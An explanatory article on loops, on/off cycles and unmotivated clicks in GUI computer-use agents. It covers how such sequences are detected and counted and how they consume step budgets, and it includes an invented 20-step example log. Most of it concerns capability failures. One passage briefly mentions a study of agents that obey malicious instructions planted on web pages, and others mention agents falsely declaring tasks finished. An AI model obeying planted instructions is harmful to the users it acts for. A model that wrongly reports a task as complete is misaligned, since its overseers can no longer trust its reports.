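# Nonsensical action sequences in GUI agents: loops, unmotivated clicks and the difficulty of finding their cause

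## What a GUI agent does, and three kinds of nonsensical sequence

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in software by reading the screen and issuing mouse and keyboard actions. A graphical user interface (GUI) is the windows, menus and buttons through which people normally use a computer. Many papers call these systems computer-use agents. A user types a request, such as booking a flight or correcting a spreadsheet, and the agent works on it one action at a time. A vision-language model, which is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, chooses the actions.

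These agents sometimes produce *nonsensical sequences*, which are runs of actions that neither advance the task nor gather information needed for it. An agent may press the same key over and over, switch a setting on and off, or right-click an empty part of the window for no visible reason. Ordinary exploration, such as opening three menus to find a command, doesn't count, because even a menu without the command narrows the search.

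To explain such a sequence, people usually start from the *trajectory*, a log of each screenshot, the reasoning the agent wrote down, and the action it took. It helps to know how an agent produces each entry.

### One step of the cycle

*Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, writes a single step as

aₜ ~ π(g, oₜ, mₜ)

Here g is the user's goal, oₜ is the agent's current view of the screen, mₜ is whatever it keeps from earlier steps, and aₜ is the next action. π is the model, and the tilde means that the action is sampled from the probabilities the model assigns to possible actions. Two runs that start from the same screen can therefore differ from the first action, unless the operator turns off the randomness.

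A program around the model, called the *harness*, does everything except choose the actions. It takes a screenshot and assembles the model's input. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) describes that input as the task instruction, the current screenshot, and a number of earlier screenshots with the model's responses to them. The earlier screenshots and responses make up the *history window*. The model then writes a response, typically some stated reasoning followed by an action in a fixed format, such as a click with two coordinates. The harness executes the action in the real application, takes a new screenshot, and repeats the cycle. The run ends when the model issues a termination action, usually called DONE, or when the run reaches its *step budget*, the maximum number of actions the operator allows.

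The size and content of the history window vary considerably between set-ups. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark used in much of this research, gave models the three most recent observations and actions. Lee and Choi used four past screenshots in their main experiments. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of office work on the Salesforce platform, gave computer-use agents a list of all past actions but only the latest screenshot. A SCUBA agent therefore has a record that it clicked somewhere, but no earlier screenshot to compare with the current screen.

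A GUI agent uses the same mouse and keyboard actions as a person. In OSWorld, these include moving the pointer, clicking with either button, dragging, scrolling, typing text, and pressing single keys or key combinations. Xie and colleagues added three actions that have no mouse or keyboard equivalent: WAIT, DONE and FAIL. The agent uses FAIL to declare a task impossible, which is the correct answer for 30 of the 369 tasks.

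To click, an agent must turn an intended target ("the Save button") into coordinates on the screen, a step called *grounding*. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes training Claude to count how many pixels across and down the pointer has to move. Grounding can fail even when the plan is sound. In one SCUBA run, the agent had to move the entry "Case" into a list by clicking an arrow button marked "Add". It clicked the word "Add" instead of the arrow, and the entry did not move. At the next step, the agent's reasoning treated the entry as added and turned to the next part of the task. Dai and colleagues blame the history format, because the list of past actions included the click but nothing to show that it had missed.

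The missed click is a *no-effect action*, one that changes nothing relevant in the application. Other examples from *GUI-Reflection* (2025), a project that trains agents to notice their own errors, include scrolling down at the bottom of a page, clicking the label of a text field instead of the field, and typing before the field is active.

### What the screenshot and the score leave out

An agent may type into an inactive field because keyboard focus, which determines where typed characters go, is often missing from the screenshot or shown only by a thin cursor. Xie and colleagues treat a computer task as a partially observable decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the application's state. *Hidden state* is whatever affects the result of the next action but is not visible in the screenshot. Besides keyboard focus, it can include the contents of the clipboard.

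*GUI-HARVEST* (2026), a study of how to improve harnesses from recorded runs, gives a clear example. The task was to rename a profile in the Chrome browser to "Thomas", and the name field showed "Thomas" in all three recorded runs. Two runs failed because the agent declared the task finished while the field was still in edit mode and the browser had not stored the new name. The agent in the successful run clicked outside the field before declaring the task finished. The study found similar failures in a presentation program and a spreadsheet, where the requested edit was visible but unsaved.

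An agent sees the screen as a series of stills, which Anthropic compares to a flipbook, so it also misses a notification that appears and vanishes between two of them. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) points out that most agents choose each action from a screenshot taken before or at the start of the reasoning. If the window changes while the model is still producing its answer, that answer is based on an outdated screen.

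Benchmarks mostly score where a run ended, not how it got there. After a run, OSWorld's evaluation script fetches files or settings from the test computer and checks them against the task. The agent receives 1 for success, a fraction for partial success on some tasks, and otherwise 0. An agent that loops for ten steps and then finishes gets the same score as one that went straight to the goal, and looping until the budget runs out earns the same 0 as misunderstanding the task from the start. The successor benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task and gives partial credit for each, but it also applies them to the final state. A poor score therefore doesn't show whether the agent looped, and someone has to read the log to find out.

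Step budgets have grown with the tasks. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 actions for tasks that took people a median of about two minutes. Dai and colleagues allowed 50, based on the number of steps human annotators needed plus a margin. *OSWorld 2.0*, whose median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, uses budgets of 150, 300 and 500. More steps can help. At the launch of computer use in October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9 percent on OSWorld and 22.0 percent with a larger budget, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). But a larger budget also allows a stuck agent to continue for longer without making progress.

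### Three kinds of nonsensical sequence

**One action repeated.** The simplest *loop* is a single action that the agent repeats without making progress. Lee and Choi show an agent that keeps pressing Ctrl+V to paste, although the clipboard is empty and nothing appears on the screen. *OpenCUA* (2025), which presents a family of openly available agents, calls this pattern "action repetition" in its error study. The model keeps predicting an incorrect action that has no observable effect.

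But repetition alone does not make a loop. In another of Lee and Choi's cases, an agent installing Miniconda, a package of Python software, had pressed Enter five times in a row to page through the licence text in a terminal window and was about to press it again. The text moved with each press, and Enter is an ordinary way to page through a licence. Lee and Choi's system classed the sequence as a loop because it judged that the installation was not advancing, which the keystrokes alone do not show. A person might well have let the agent press Enter a few more times. The next section covers the rules researchers use to decide what counts as a loop.

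In **a short cycle of actions**, the agent alternates between two or more actions that undo one another. *See, Think, Act* (2025), a study of how agents handle on/off switches, describes an agent whose task required a switch to be on. The switch was already on, but the agent read it as off and clicked it, which turned it off. The agent then kept turning the switch on and off until the task failed. The grounding was right and the application responded to every click, so a search for no-effect actions would find nothing wrong. The clicks are futile only as a pair, because the second undoes the first. Cycles can also have more than two steps, such as a click, a scroll and another click, repeated in that order.

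An **unmotivated action** is a single action, such as a right-click or a scroll, for which neither the task nor the agent's stated reasoning gives a purpose. The definition includes the reasoning because a click in a strange place may be a sensible click that missed its target. The SCUBA agent's click on the word "Add" looks odd in a screenshot, but the task explains it.

Published examples of this kind are scarcer than those of loops. ICLR Blogposts' *Computer Use Survey* mentions agents being distracted from the task by an irrelevant element on a web page, and treats this, together with repeated failed actions, as a weakness in planning. Anthropic's account of its October 2024 launch reports that while staff were recording demonstrations, Claude left a coding task and began to look through photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Anthropic describes this in one sentence, as an amusing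 error, and publishes neither the log nor an explanation. Its remark that Claude took "a break" is a joke and gives no evidence of motive. Without the reasoning that Claude wrote at that moment, we cannot be certain that the detour was unmotivated in the sense defined above, since a mistaken click followed by several consistent ones could look much the same.

The three kinds often occur together. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes "stuck regions" in long runs, where the agent keeps acting without real progress, and reports substantially more repetition in failed runs than in successful ones. This is a correlation, and some of it is expected because an agent that cannot find the way forward has more opportunities to repeat an action.

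It is less clear how far this applies to the strongest current systems, since Lee and Choi studied small models that run on local hardware. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original benchmark. On its own, much longer tasks, it finds that leading agents lose track of constraints, guess instead of asking, and skip checks, and that basic control of the interface is no longer the main cause of their failures. The agents also struggle most when a task depends on hidden state, and they use less than 7 percent of their budget to find and repair their own errors. These results don't rule out loops, but they suggest that a loop in a strong agent is more likely to be related to the state of the task than to an inability to click a button.

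### An example log of 20 steps

The following log is an invented example that contains both a cycle and unmotivated actions. The agent's task is to change the title of a slide from "Draft" to "Final" in at most 20 steps.

| Steps | Action | What happens in the application |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Open the presentation, then select the slide | The slide appears, with the title "Draft" |
| 3–10 | Double-click the title, then press Escape; four times in all | Editing starts and ends, four times |
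| 11 | Right-click a blank area | A menu opens |
| 12 | Press Escape | The menu closes |
| 13 | Scroll down | The view moves down |
| 14 | Scroll up | The view moves back |
| 15–20 | Double-click the title, then press Escape; three times in all | Editing starts and ends, three times |
| End | None | The harness stops the run; the title still reads "Draft" |

After step 3 the title is open for editing, and the agent only has to select the old text, type "Final", leave the field and declare the task done. Instead it presses Escape, which ends the editing before any text has changed. Escape would have been a reasonable way to leave the field after typing. Over the whole run, the agent opens and closes the title seven times.

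Steps 11 to 14 interrupt the cycle, which then resumes. The stated reasoning gives no purpose for the right-click in step 11 or the scrolling in step 13, so both are unmotivated actions. Steps 12 and 14 only undo them, by closing the menu and restoring the view. From step 3 onwards, every pair of steps cancels out, so the application is in the same state after step 20 as it was after step 2. Because the title is still "Draft", a benchmark that checks the final state would award 0, the same score an agent would get for opening the slide and then doing nothing.

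Two of the published cases each resemble the log in one respect. The on/off switch case in *See, Think, Act* has the same alternation, with each action reversing the one before, but the switch's state can be read from the screen. The Chrome profile case in *GUI-HARVEST* has the same kind of hidden state, a text field that may or may not be in edit mode, but the agent typed the new text and stopped too early instead of looping.

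## Recognising and counting nonsensical sequences

The repetition in the example log is easy to see because the table describes 20 steps in words. A real log can contain hundreds of screenshots, and researchers who compare agents have to count loops in thousands of runs. They need a rule that a program or an annotator can apply consistently to every run. The rules that take the least work to apply use only the recorded actions. It takes more work to compare screenshots, match the run to a map of the application, or have a model read the log.

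### Comparing actions

The simplest rule flags any action that is identical to the one before it. This would catch the agent in Lee and Choi's study that keeps pressing Ctrl+V, but it flags nothing in the example log, where the agent alternates between double-clicking and pressing Escape.

A sliding window compares each action with several earlier ones. If aₜ is the action at step t and w is the length of the window, the number of earlier matches is

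Cₜ = number of values k from 1 to w for which aₜ₋ₖ = aₜ

The rule flags step t when Cₜ is at least r, a threshold the analyst chooses. Setting both w and r to 1 gives the rule for identical neighbours. With w = 2 and r = 1, the rule first flags step 5, where the agent double-clicks the title as it did at step 3, and then flags steps 6 to 10. It also flags step 12, where the agent presses Escape as it did at step 10, although Escape was a sensible way to close the menu at step 12. When the agent returns to the title at step 15, its earlier double-clicks are outside the window, so the rule doesn't flag another step until step 17.

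A window of six steps also catches steps 15 and 16. Detecting a cycle of n different actions requires a window of at least n steps. But longer windows also flag more ordinary work, since many tasks require the same key or toolbar button every few steps. Raising r reduces these false alarms but delays the warning. With w = 4 and r = 2, the first flag comes at step 7.

The analyst also has to decide when two actions are the same. An agent may click a title and, two steps later, click it again five pixels to the left. A program that compares exact coordinates treats these as different actions and misses the loop, while one with a wide tolerance can treat clicks on two neighbouring buttons as the same action. *VLAA-GUI* (2026), a framework for building GUI agents that includes a loop detector, compares each action together with its target. This solves the problem of small differences in coordinates,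 provided that the log records the agent's intended target.

### Comparing screens

The detector in *VLAA-GUI* also counts how often the same screen recurs, and treats three recurrences without progress as a sign that the agent's approach has failed. A simple version of this rule fires when an identical screen appears for the third time. In the example log, the slide with the title "Draft" and no open text field appears after steps 2, 4 and 6, so the rule fires after step 6, one step later than the window of two. But the rule works whichever actions led back to the screen, so it would catch an agent that closed the field with Escape once and by clicking outside it the next time, which a comparison of actions could miss.

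| Rule | First fires | Steps flagged in the example log |
|---|---|---|
| Same action as the previous step | Never | 0 |
| Same action within the last 2 steps | Step 5 | 11 |
| Same action within the last 6 steps | Step 5 | 13 |
| Same screen for at least the third time | After step 6 | 13 |

None of these rules flags step 11 or step 13, the right-click and the scroll for which the agent gave no purpose. Each occurs only once and leads to a screen the agent hasn't seen before. Repetition rules therefore can't find unmotivated actions, although they flag some of the steps that undo them.

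Two screenshots of the same state are rarely identical in every pixel, because the clock advances, a cursor blinks or an advertisement changes. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this in GraceBench, a benchmark of tasks on Android phones. Its program computes one fingerprint from the screenshot and another from the structure of the screen, which includes the number of elements, the number of clickable ones, and up to 18 controls that stay the same between visits. It leaves out prices, popularity counts, usernames and other text that changes by itself.

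Leaving out such details can hide real changes. When a person presses a plus button to raise an order from one item to five, only one digit changes each time, so a comparison that ignores all digits would record the same screen five times and count the presses as a loop. The structural fingerprint also requires the application's list of screen elements, which Android can supply but an agent that works from desktop screenshots may not have.

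### Matching the run to a map

Comparing screens shows that the agent has been on a screen before, but not whether it should be there. To check this, Zhang and colleagues use a UI transition graph, in which each node is a state of the application and each edge is an action that leads from one state to another.

To draw the maps, an AI agent explored ten Android applications while a program recorded the screens and carried out one action at a time. The program blocked payments, orders and changes to permissions. People then reviewed the maps, which contain 2,909 states and 3,116 transitions in total. For each task, the researchers marked the part of the map that contains workable routes to the goal, including alternatives.

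An evaluator based on an AI model then takes each step of a run, compares the screens before and after the action with the map, and assigns one of four labels:

- *On path*: the step follows a valid transition in the task's part of the map.
- *Stagnation*: the step causes no meaningful change of state.
- *Deviation*: the step leaves the task's part of the map, or reaches a state that is not on the map.
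- *Recovery*: the step returns from such a detour.

The evaluator also watches a short video clip of each step to catch changes that fall between two screenshots.

If someone drew such a map for the presentation program in the example log, the double-click at step 3 would be on path. The right-click at step 11 would probably be a deviation and the Escape at step 12 a recovery, so the map can reveal one of the unmotivated actions that the repetition rules miss. The scroll at step 13 could be stagnation or a deviation, depending on whether the scrolled view counts as a separate state. But without the agent's stated reasoning, the map isn't enough to distinguish an unmotivated action from a click that missed its target, because both may lead to the same wrong state.

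The Escape presses at steps 4, 6, 8 and 10 don't fit the four labels well. They change the state and undo progress, but they never leave the task's part of the map. Zhang and colleagues record loops separately, as events that can span many steps, and count repeated transitions between the same two states as a loop. The sequence of double-clicks and Escapes fits this definition well.

The main burden of the method is the map, which someone has to build and check for every application and revise when the application changes. The map may also be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to cover every function of the ten applications, so the method could label a sensible step a deviation when an agent finds a valid route through an unmapped screen.

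### Asking a model to judge

A model that reads the log needs no map and can take the task and the agent's reasoning into account. The detector in *VLAA-GUI* calls an external model to find unproductive patterns that its counters would miss. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a study of how phone agents recover from failure, uses a model to label individual steps. The prompt requires the model to describe the screen as it was before the action, what the agent attempted and why, and what visibly changed, and then to label the step as valid, incomplete or stagnant.

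The instructions also set how much repetition the model should tolerate. A first attempt that the agent can reverse, such as opening a possible route or tapping the wrong place without harm, does not count as an error. Repeating a route counts as an error only if it has already failed and there is still no material progress. Under these rules, the first double-click and Escape in the example log would probably pass, while the later ones would count as stagnation. The right-click and the scroll might pass too, since each is a first, reversible attempt.

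A model judge is more flexible than a counter, but its decisions are harder to reproduce. It requires at least one extra model call, its answer can depend on the wording of the prompt, and it works from the same incomplete screenshots as the agent. Its judgements can also be debatable, as when Lee and Choi's system classed the Miniconda installation as a loop.

### Purposeful repetition, invisible effects and exploration

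Much useful computer work is repetitive. Someone looking for a name in a long list may scroll ten times in a row, and someone filling in a form may press "Next" on every page. The rule for identical neighbouring actions flags both. One of the counters in *VLAA-GUI* removes these false alarms by also requiring that the action leave the screen unchanged. Scrolling then becomes suspicious only at the end of the list, when no new names appear.

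However, a changing screen doesn't guarantee progress. An agent that swipes through an endless video feed to find a particular clip sees something new each time, whether or not the clip exists. Comparing actions and screens can't show whether this swiping is nonsensical. Someone has to decide how long the search is worthwhile, and if the same screen has a search box, even the second swipe might be a poor choice.

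Some correct actions change nothing visible. Pressing Ctrl+S may save a document without any sign on the screen, and copying text changes only the clipboard. *AndroidFlux* therefore tells its judge not to infer failure solely from an unchanged screen after a correctly aimed action such as saving, deleting or moving an item. Anyone with access to the computer can also check the result directly, for example by looking at when the file was last changed.

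Repeating an action without visible change is sometimes useful because the agent is waiting for something. An agent that expects a confirmation email may refresh the inbox four times and see the same screen each time before the message appears on the fifth. If the log ends after the fourth refresh, an annotator has to judge whether the waiting made sense mostly from the task and the agent's reasoning.

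Exploration mainly causes false alarms in rules that count how often a screen appears. Suppose an agent looking for a setting opens the "Display" page, goes back, opens "Sound", goes back, and opens "Privacy". The main settings page appears three times, although the agent is only exploring. A better rule flags a step if the agent has already taken the same action on the same screen. It doesn't flag the settings example, because the agent opens a different page each time. It doesn't flag scrolling through a list either, because the screen changes with each scroll. In the example log, it flags step 5, where the agent double-clicks the title from the same view as at step 3.

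The combined rule is probably the best low-effort choice for someone who has only a log. It still misses the agent in the endless feed and flags the one that refreshes its inbox, so a person should read the flagged passages before calling them loops.

### How labelling rules differ

Even people who read the same log carefully may disagree, because their instructions define errors differently. In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) compiled 2,264 computer-use actions and assessed whether each was aligned with the user's request. They count an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction and not someone else's, causes no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and can reasonably count as a contribution to the task. An aligned action may still be inefficient, exploratory or unsuccessful, as long as it is a genuine attempt to help.

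Under this definition, a click aimed at the right button is aligned even if it has no effect. The researchers were mainly interested in agents that obey malicious instructions on a web page or do harm by accident, so it makes sense that they tolerate clumsy attempts. But an analyst who uses their labels to look for loops would miss many of them, because an annotator who judges each failed click on its own could take it for a genuine attempt.

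Ning and colleagues also removed some of the most relevant material before labelling began. An experienced annotator filtered out steps that seemed uninformative, including waits and clicks on empty regions. This filter might have removed the right-click at step 11 of the example log. Three annotators then labelled the remaining steps and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. The high value shows that the annotators applied the definition consistently, but it doesn't show whether the definition suits the study of loops.

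Of the 2,264 actions, 228 were harmless but irrelevant to the task, such as opening an unrelated application. This category is the closest to unmotivated actions. The number doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers kept runs in which an attack on the agent had succeeded and inserted deviations into other runs to collect enough examples of each kind.

Zhang and colleagues judge the same behaviour more strictly. They count a well-aimed click as stagnation if it has no meaningful effect, and a look at an irrelevant menu as a deviation even if the agent had a good reason for it. *AndroidFlux* falls between the two approaches because it excuses the first failed attempt but penalises the repeat. Three annotators, each correctly applying a different one of these schemes, could therefore give the same exploratory click three different labels.

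The number of loops a study reports also depends on its failure categories. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), a comparison of agents that use the screen with agents that use typed commands, sorted 80 failed GUI runs by their main type of failure. It attributed 61.3 percent to problems in carrying out the workflow and 38.7 percent to problems in finding the right screen or control. These two categories cover all the runs and neither is specific to repetition, so any loops are included in them, and the published percentages don't show how many there were.

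*AndroidDaily* (2026), a benchmark of everyday phone applications, lists "memory-induced action loops" as one of four dominant types of failure in three specialised GUI models. In these loops, the agent cycles between a few states until its budget runs out. Because the name gives memory as the cause, an annotator who sees a loop with a different cause, or no clear cause, has to decide whether it belongs in the category.

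### Loops in GraceBench

Of these studies, GraceBench counts loops in the most detail. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models on 169 tasks, once with an instruction that stated only the user's goal and once with an instruction that described a workable route step by step. This produced 3,718 runs on physical Android phones. Each task stayed within one application, and the agents could tap, swipe, type, press Enter, go back, wait or declare the task complete. Each run was limited to 15 actions. The reference routes average about seven steps, so a typical task leaves room for some mistakes, but the longest route needs all 15.

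The researchers measure the extent of looping with the *loop burden rate*:

LBR = |L| / |D|

Here L is the set of steps in detected loops, and D is the set of all steps except the final declaration that the task is complete. D includes waits because repeated waits also use up the budget.

In the example log, steps 3 to 10 and 15 to 20 belong to the cycle of double-clicks and Escapes, which is 14 of 20 steps, or a loop burden of 0.70. The result depends on choices that the formula leaves open. Zhang and colleagues give no minimum number of repetitions for a loop. If an analyst required at least four uninterrupted repetitions, only steps 3 to 10 would count and the burden would fall to 0.40. If the analyst instead counted steps 3 to 20 as one loop, including the interruption at steps 11 to 14, the burden would rise to 0.90.

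The researchers calculate the loop burden for a group of runs using only the runs that contain a loop. They divide the number of loop steps in those runs by the total number of steps in them. A model that loops in one run out of a hundred can therefore have the same loop burden as a model that loops in every run. The *loop incidence*, which is the share of runs that contain at least one loop, measures how often loops occur.

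| | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Loop incidence, step-by-step instructions | 20.7% | 65.3% |
| Loop incidence, goal only | 27.5% | 65.2% |
| Loop burden, step-by-step instructions | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Loop burden, goal only | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Loops are common in both successful and failed runs, but far more common in failed ones. Applying these shares to the 1,294 successes and 2,424 failures gives about 1,890 runs with a loop, or about half of the total. Roughly 84 percent of those runs failed, compared with 46 percent of the runs without a loop. This doesn't prove that loops caused the failures, since failing runs often last longer and so have more chances to loop.

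The step-by-step instructions made almost no difference to how often loops occurred in failed runs. When the same model completed the same task under both instructions, loops were about four percentage points more common with the shorter version, but the 95 percent interval runs from slightly below zero to nine points. Telling the agent which route to take may reduce loops a little, but it clearly doesn't eliminate them.

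Even among the 1,294 successful runs, 663 (51.24 percent) contained at least one deviation or loop. In 126 of the successful runs, the agent looped without ever leaving the task's part of the map, so a check only for wrong screens would have missed the problem.

The models differ in how much they loop and how often they leave the route. The deviation rate is the share of steps, excluding waits and the final declaration, that the evaluator labelled as deviations. The results below are for models given step-by-step instructions.

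| Model | Tasks completed | Deviation rate | Loop burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 59.8% | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.1% | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.5% | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.7% | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 32.5% | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 27.2% | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 23.7% | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct | 16.6% | 0.33 | 0.56 |
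| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 10.1% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7.1% | 0.40 | 0.73 |

Models that complete more tasks generally loop less, but there are exceptions. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completes only a tenth of the tasks, yet it has a lower loop burden than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which completes half. UI-TARS fails mostly by leaving the route, which it does in about half of its steps. Qwen3.8-27B leaves the route much less often, but when it loops, the loop takes up about three quarters of the run.

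GPT-5.6 Sol completes the most tasks, but it recovered from only 56 to 58 percent of its deviations, the lowest share among the 11 models under either instruction. This may be partly because a strong agent avoids easy mistakes and is left with the difficult ones. Zhang and colleagues note that their recovery scores depend on how hard the errors are.

The ranking of models by loop burden is fairly stable. The researchers split the tasks into two halves 1,000 times and ranked the models on each half. The rank correlation between the two halves averaged 0.93 with step-by-step instructions and 0.84 with the goal alone, where 1 means an identical order. So the differences in the table are unlikely to come from a few unusual tasks, at least within these ten applications.

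Because AI models produced the step labels, Zhang and colleagues had human experts review 3,487 steps without seeing those labels, the name of the agent or the outcome of the run. Agreement was highest for loops, with a Cohen's kappa (a version of kappa for two sets of labels) of 0.87, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the other labels. The audit did not cover the two specialised GUI models, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, because the audit material included no video of their runs.

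### Why other studies report less repetition, or more

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, also found repetition to be a common problem on phones. They compared three GUI agents with agents that control an Android phone through typed commands and never see the screen. Both groups failed most often by not following the task's specification, which happened in 73 percent of failed GUI runs and 87 percent of failed command-line runs. Among the remaining problems, step repetition and stopping too early were the most prominent for GUI agents, while command-line agents more often acted against their own reasoning or checked their work poorly.

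The researchers obtained these figures by using a program to summarise and group the failed runs, then having Claude Opus 4.7 match the groups to a fixed list of failure types. They calibrated the instructions for this step against two human annotators. A run could receive several labels, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. They measure how many failed runs contain a problem, but not how many steps it took.

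The comparison suggests that agents repeat themselves more when they work through the screen, but the difference could come partly from the models. Although Gu and colleagues gave both groups the same tasks and scoring, the GUI agents used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the command-line agents used models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

*OSWorld 2.0* divides the runs of five models into five-step windows and breaks the action budget down into 15 kinds of activity. Visual grounding takes the largest share, at 15.5 percent, while "repeat churn", the category for repetition, almost never exceeds 2 percent for any model. Compared with the 65 percent incidence in GraceBench's failed runs, the problem seems to have nearly disappeared.

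Part of the gap comes from the unit of measurement. GraceBench's 65 percent is a share of runs, and one short loop is enough for a run to count. The 2 percent in *OSWorld 2.0* is a share of the action budget across all runs, including long stretches of ordinary work. Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 steps per task when it performs one action at a time, so 2 percent is about six steps. Six steps would be 40 percent of a 15-step run on a phone.

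The unit of counting explains only some of the difference between the two benchmarks. About half of all GraceBench runs contain a loop, and those runs spend around 60 percent of their steps in it. If runs with and without loops were equally long, roughly 30 percent of all steps would belong to loops, which is still about 15 times the share in the other benchmark. The true GraceBench share is probably higher, because looping runs tend to last longer.

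Differences between the models account for some of this. GraceBench includes small and inexpensive models that loop heavily, while the analysis in *OSWorld 2.0* is weighted towards large ones. But GPT-5.5 appears in both, and its loop burden in GraceBench was 0.45 with step-by-step instructions and 0.52 with the goal alone. For loops to take up only 2 percent of its steps in GraceBench, it would have to loop in about one run in 25. Zhang and colleagues don't publish its loop incidence, but one in 25 would be remarkably low, given that more than a fifth of even the successful runs across all models contain loops. It is more likely that GPT-5.5 repeats itself more on the phone tasks, or that the two studies count different things.

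The tasks are a plausible cause. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 devotes 78 percent of its budget to code, programming interfaces and files, so when a button doesn't respond, the model can often edit the underlying file instead. GraceBench allows only taps, swipes, typing and a few other screen actions, so an agent that can't operate a control has fewer alternatives. The desktop tasks also contain many kinds of work, and an agent stuck on one part may still take hundreds of steps on the rest.

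The definitions also differ. GraceBench looks for repeated transitions between the same states, while *OSWorld 2.0* sorts stretches of a run by activity. If each stretch gets only one category, five failed attempts to click the same button might count as visual grounding instead of repetition. Waiting makes up 13.9 percent of all actions in *OSWorld 2.0*, and the published totals don't separate useful waits from pointless ones.

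The choice of category matters a great deal. *OSWorld 2.0* also classifies the broader strategy of each run, and there it finds a churn rate of 24 percent for MiniMax M3 and 18 percent for Qwen 3.7-Plus. Churn here means wavering between approaches, such as working through the screen and writing code, which an agent can do without ever repeating an action. Quoting the 24 percent as a rate of loops would overstate the problem, while the 2 percent may leave out agents that keep changing methods and make no progress.

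Applying the same loop rule to both sets of logs would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the definitions. *OSWorld 2.0* has released its agents' runs, so other researchers could start by searching the desktop logs for repeated actions on the same screen.

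## How loops use up the step budget

The damage a loop does depends on the step budget, when the loop starts, how long it lasts, and how many steps the rest of the task needs.

Many step budgets fall between GraceBench's 15 actions and *OSWorld 2.0*'s 500 steps. *BrowserForge* (2026), a system that runs many browser sessions in parallel, allows 30 steps, and agents in published OSWorld results had limits of 15, 50 or 100. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 250 for desktop tasks with about nine dependent subgoals each.

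### What a score of 0 leaves open

An unfinished task usually scores 0 whether or not the agent looped. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models labelled all the runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them. In 16 runs the agent had solved the task but the checker had wrongly rejected the result, and in seven the task was broken. Another five remained unclear, which left 122 genuine failures.

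Repetition was the decisive error in 56 of these 122 runs, or 46 percent. In 36 of them the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect, and in the other 20 it kept returning to a plan that didn't work. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". The split between the two groups is less certain than the total number of failures, because the AI judges agreed only moderately on the type of failure (kappa = 0.41).

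An exhausted budget doesn't prove that the agent looped. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes runs that reached the step limit because the task was long. In one group of tasks, the agent had to find several invoices in an email program, download them and write a new email. In the error analysis of *BrowserForge*, 8 percent of runs used all 30 steps without a recognisable repetitive pattern, while 71 percent showed repeated clicks, repeated returns to an earlier page, or a long series of scrolls at the end. The 71 percent may include some ordinary exploration, since a run counts if it uses the "back" command three times.

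When agents loop, the loop can take up most of a failed run. Abhyankar and colleagues report in slides for the MLSys 2026 conference that looping wasted 66 percent of the steps in tasks that failed after 50 or more steps. In their example, the agent recognises that it clicked in the wrong place, plans again to open the same folder, and clicks the same coordinates. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) finds similar proportions outside graphical interfaces. In three sets of tasks, repeated steps made up 48, 88 and 77 percent of all steps in failed runs. The study counts a step as repeated only if the agent has already taken the same action in the same state at least twice, so these figures leave out the start of each loop.

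### The chance of leaving a loop in time

Suppose an agent has a budget of B steps and enters a loop after t steps. Once it leaves the loop, it needs r more steps to finish the task. It must therefore leave within B − t − r steps. If it has the same chance p of leaving at each step, the chance that it is still in the loop after that time is (1 − p) multiplied by itself B − t − r times. This gives

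P(finish) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^(B − t − r)

The step on which the agent leaves the loop counts as part of the loop. If B is no larger than t + r, the agent has no steps left for the loop, so the chance is zero.

For an agent that enters a loop after 12 steps and needs 10 more to finish, the formula gives these upper limits:

| Budget | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0 |
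| 100 steps | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 250 steps | above 0.99 | 0.90 | 0 |

A larger budget helps most when the agent eventually leaves loops but takes many steps to do so. With p = 0.01, doubling the budget from 50 to 100 steps more than doubles the chance of finishing. If p = 0, the agent uses the extra 50 steps and still fails.

The real chance is lower than these figures if the agent can make another mistake after it leaves the loop. It may enter a second loop or have to repair something it changed during the first. It can also end the loop by wrongly declaring the task finished, and Lee and Choi found that larger budgets shifted failures towards such false completions.

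An agent can lose any chance of finishing its task well before the harness stops the run. In the 20-step example log from the first section, the title is open for editing after step 15, and the agent could still finish the task in four more steps. At step 16, the agent presses Escape and closes the field. It now needs five steps but has only four left, so it can no longer finish the task.

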